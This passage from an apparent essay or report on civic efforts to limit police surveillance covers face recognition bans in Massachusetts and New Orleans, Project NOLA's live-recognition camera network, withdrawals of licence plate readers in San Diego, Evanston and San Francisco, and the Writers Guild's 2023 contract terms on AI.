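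Some police departments read the bans as letting them use face recognition results from other agencies. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, a spokesperson said officers could use such evidence from another police agency but not from a business. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought both were acceptable, although a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Northampton's law contained no such exceptions. Police in Boston might also get results through other agencies, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). A city can stop its own officers from running a search, but it has no authority over state police who offer to run one for them.

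### New Orleans

New Orleans banned face recognition, loosened the ban and then found that a private network had gone further than either law allowed. The city council passed the ban six to one in December 2020, along with bans on predictive policing and two other kinds of surveillance. A month earlier, the local news site The Lens had revealed, after years of denials, that the police were getting face recognition results through the FBI and the state police.

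The grassroots group Eye on Surveillance had worked on the law with a councilman. Their draft required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the council removed those requirements and dropped a proposed ban on licence plate readers. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* describes another gap, which let the city use face recognition evidence if no city official had requested it or known that somebody was producing it.

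The full ban lasted about 19 months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted four to two to let police request face recognition when investigating violent offences, Police Magazine (2022) reported. It added further rules the following month. The council had planned to require a judge's approval for each request, but the judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

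That year, the non-profit Project NOLA added live face recognition to its network of private cameras. Its founder, the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, told NPR that the network had more than 5,000 cameras, about 200 of which could recognise faces. Those cameras searched passing crowds for roughly 250 people on the group's "hot lists" and alerted the police when they found one. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), the ACLU's advocacy director in Louisiana said that city law allowed face recognition in some investigations but not this kind of live tracking.

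The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might be illegal, and the Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May. Kirkpatrick supported the technology and asked the council to loosen the rules. Two council members proposed an ordinance to do so, but one of them withdrew it in August (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Lagarde said at the time that Project NOLA was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies.

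The pause did not end the city police's involvement either. A privacy researcher obtained emails showing that in November 2025 officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA and asking it to find the suspects in them. When the researcher complained, the department replied that these requests did not count as using face recognition. Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) infers in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the practice probably continued into 2026, but admits there is no proof. The ACLU is campaigning against the network, but the emails are good evidence for the months they cover.

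In New Orleans, the law restricted the police, but much of the power over face recognition moved to Project NOLA, a private organisation. Lagarde argues that this is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. That gives bar owners a say, but not the people who walk past their bars. Residents who dislike the police's methods can vote for a different council, but they can't vote on who runs Project NOLA.

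The law was still worth having because it gave Kirkpatrick a reason to pause the alerts and gave critics a rule to cite. The council also never passed the change that would have made the arrangement legal. The city kept debating other police technology. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, although the department was planning to expand the drone programme. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that a month later the city turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing.

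### Licence plate readers

The newest wave of withdrawals concerns automated licence plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars so that police can search for where a vehicle has been. Many American cities lease theirs from the company Flock Safety. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to end the city's use of them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). *This City Just Became the Largest to Nuke Flock Safety Cameras* (Charles, 2026) describes San Diego as the largest city to do so. The mayor had the power to veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

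Opposition to the cameras is unusually broad. Charles writes for a conservative news site, while EFF and the ACLU have fought police surveillance for decades. This breadth may help the withdrawals last, since a change of party on a city council would be less likely to reverse them.

Cancelling a contract does not necessarily remove the cameras. Evanston, Illinois, ended its agreement with Flock in August 2025. The company took its cameras down, then put them back up without the city's permission. The city formally demanded that Flock remove them and covered them in the meantime.

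A city can also change suppliers. SoundThinking, which bought PredPol's technology, sells a plate reader called PlateRanger, and other companies compete for the same customers. If a council objects only to how Flock handles data, its police may be photographing the same cars a year later with another company's equipment. San Diego voted too recently to know what its police will use in the long run. Even if they stop using plate readers, residents who drive to another city may still pass cameras there.

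In September 2026, San Francisco announced that it would keep its license plate readers but tighten the rules for using them. Writing for EFF, Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) dismissed the changes in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*. Their doubts seem reasonable, since Sturm (2026) reports in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches of the city's data.

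San Francisco's police also keep the photographs longer than other Bay Area forces do. They say a 2023 city ordinance leaves them no choice, but Solinsky Duryea (2026) points out in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the elected supervisors who approved the ordinance could change it. The supervisors will have an obvious opportunity to reconsider when the contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

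### Laws and organisations that outlast a campaign

Some campaigns do change who decides next time, and San Diego is one of the better examples. Residents who campaigned against the city's "smart" streetlights helped win a 2022 ordinance that requires council approval for surveillance technology and created a privacy board to advise the council. In 2023 the council approved the plate readers against the board's advice, but three years later it voted to get rid of them.

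Even with the ordinance in place, the council did not refuse at first. The ordinance still helped opponents, because the police could no longer make such choices without a public vote, and opponents who lost once could try again with the council. It is hard to tell how much the ordinance contributed to the 2026 decision, since a council can end a contract without such an ordinance, and cities across the country were turning against Flock at the time.

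Oversight laws can also weaken over time. San Francisco's ban on face recognition was part of a broader law that required departments to get the supervisors' approval for any surveillance technology, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* (2019). In March 2024, the city's voters passed a measure that lets police use new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the supervisors prepared to consider a long bill that would further reduce oversight. Few people turn out to defend a procedure, and a clause in a long bill attracts far less public attention than a visible camera does.

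A standing organisation can watch for such changes. Eye on Surveillance promised to keep fighting for the parts of its proposal that New Orleans had dropped, and TechTonic Justice uses experience from one state's lawsuit in the next. But such groups give people no formal authority over a system, and they need money to survive between crises.

American film and television writers won formal authority over the use of AI in their work. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, mainly over pay and working conditions but also over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot be a writer and its output is not source material. Without this rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a rough story and paid a writer the lower rate for adapting it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio cannot require them to. It must also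 tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material.

No organisation withdrew a system, so this case would not appear in a study of abandonment. Yet it does better on the first test than most withdrawals, because the writers gained a say over any AI tool, including those not yet built. Like the airport drivers who switched off their apps, the writers withheld labour the companies needed. But they also had a union that could negotiate a written agreement and bring a complaint if a studio broke it.

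The terms protect only writers who work under the union's contract, and they depend on studios being honest, since a writer may not be able to tell whether a rough outline came from a person or a machine. The contract also ran only until 1 May 2026, so the union had to bargain over AI again less than three years after the strike.

The writers did not win a ban on using their scripts to train AI. The union only reserved the right to argue that such training was prohibited, and the contract could not bind AI companies that had not signed it. In December 2024 the union urged the studios, which own the copyright in most of the scripts, to take legal action against companies that had used them. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June, but over pictures of their characters, and any damages will go to the studios.
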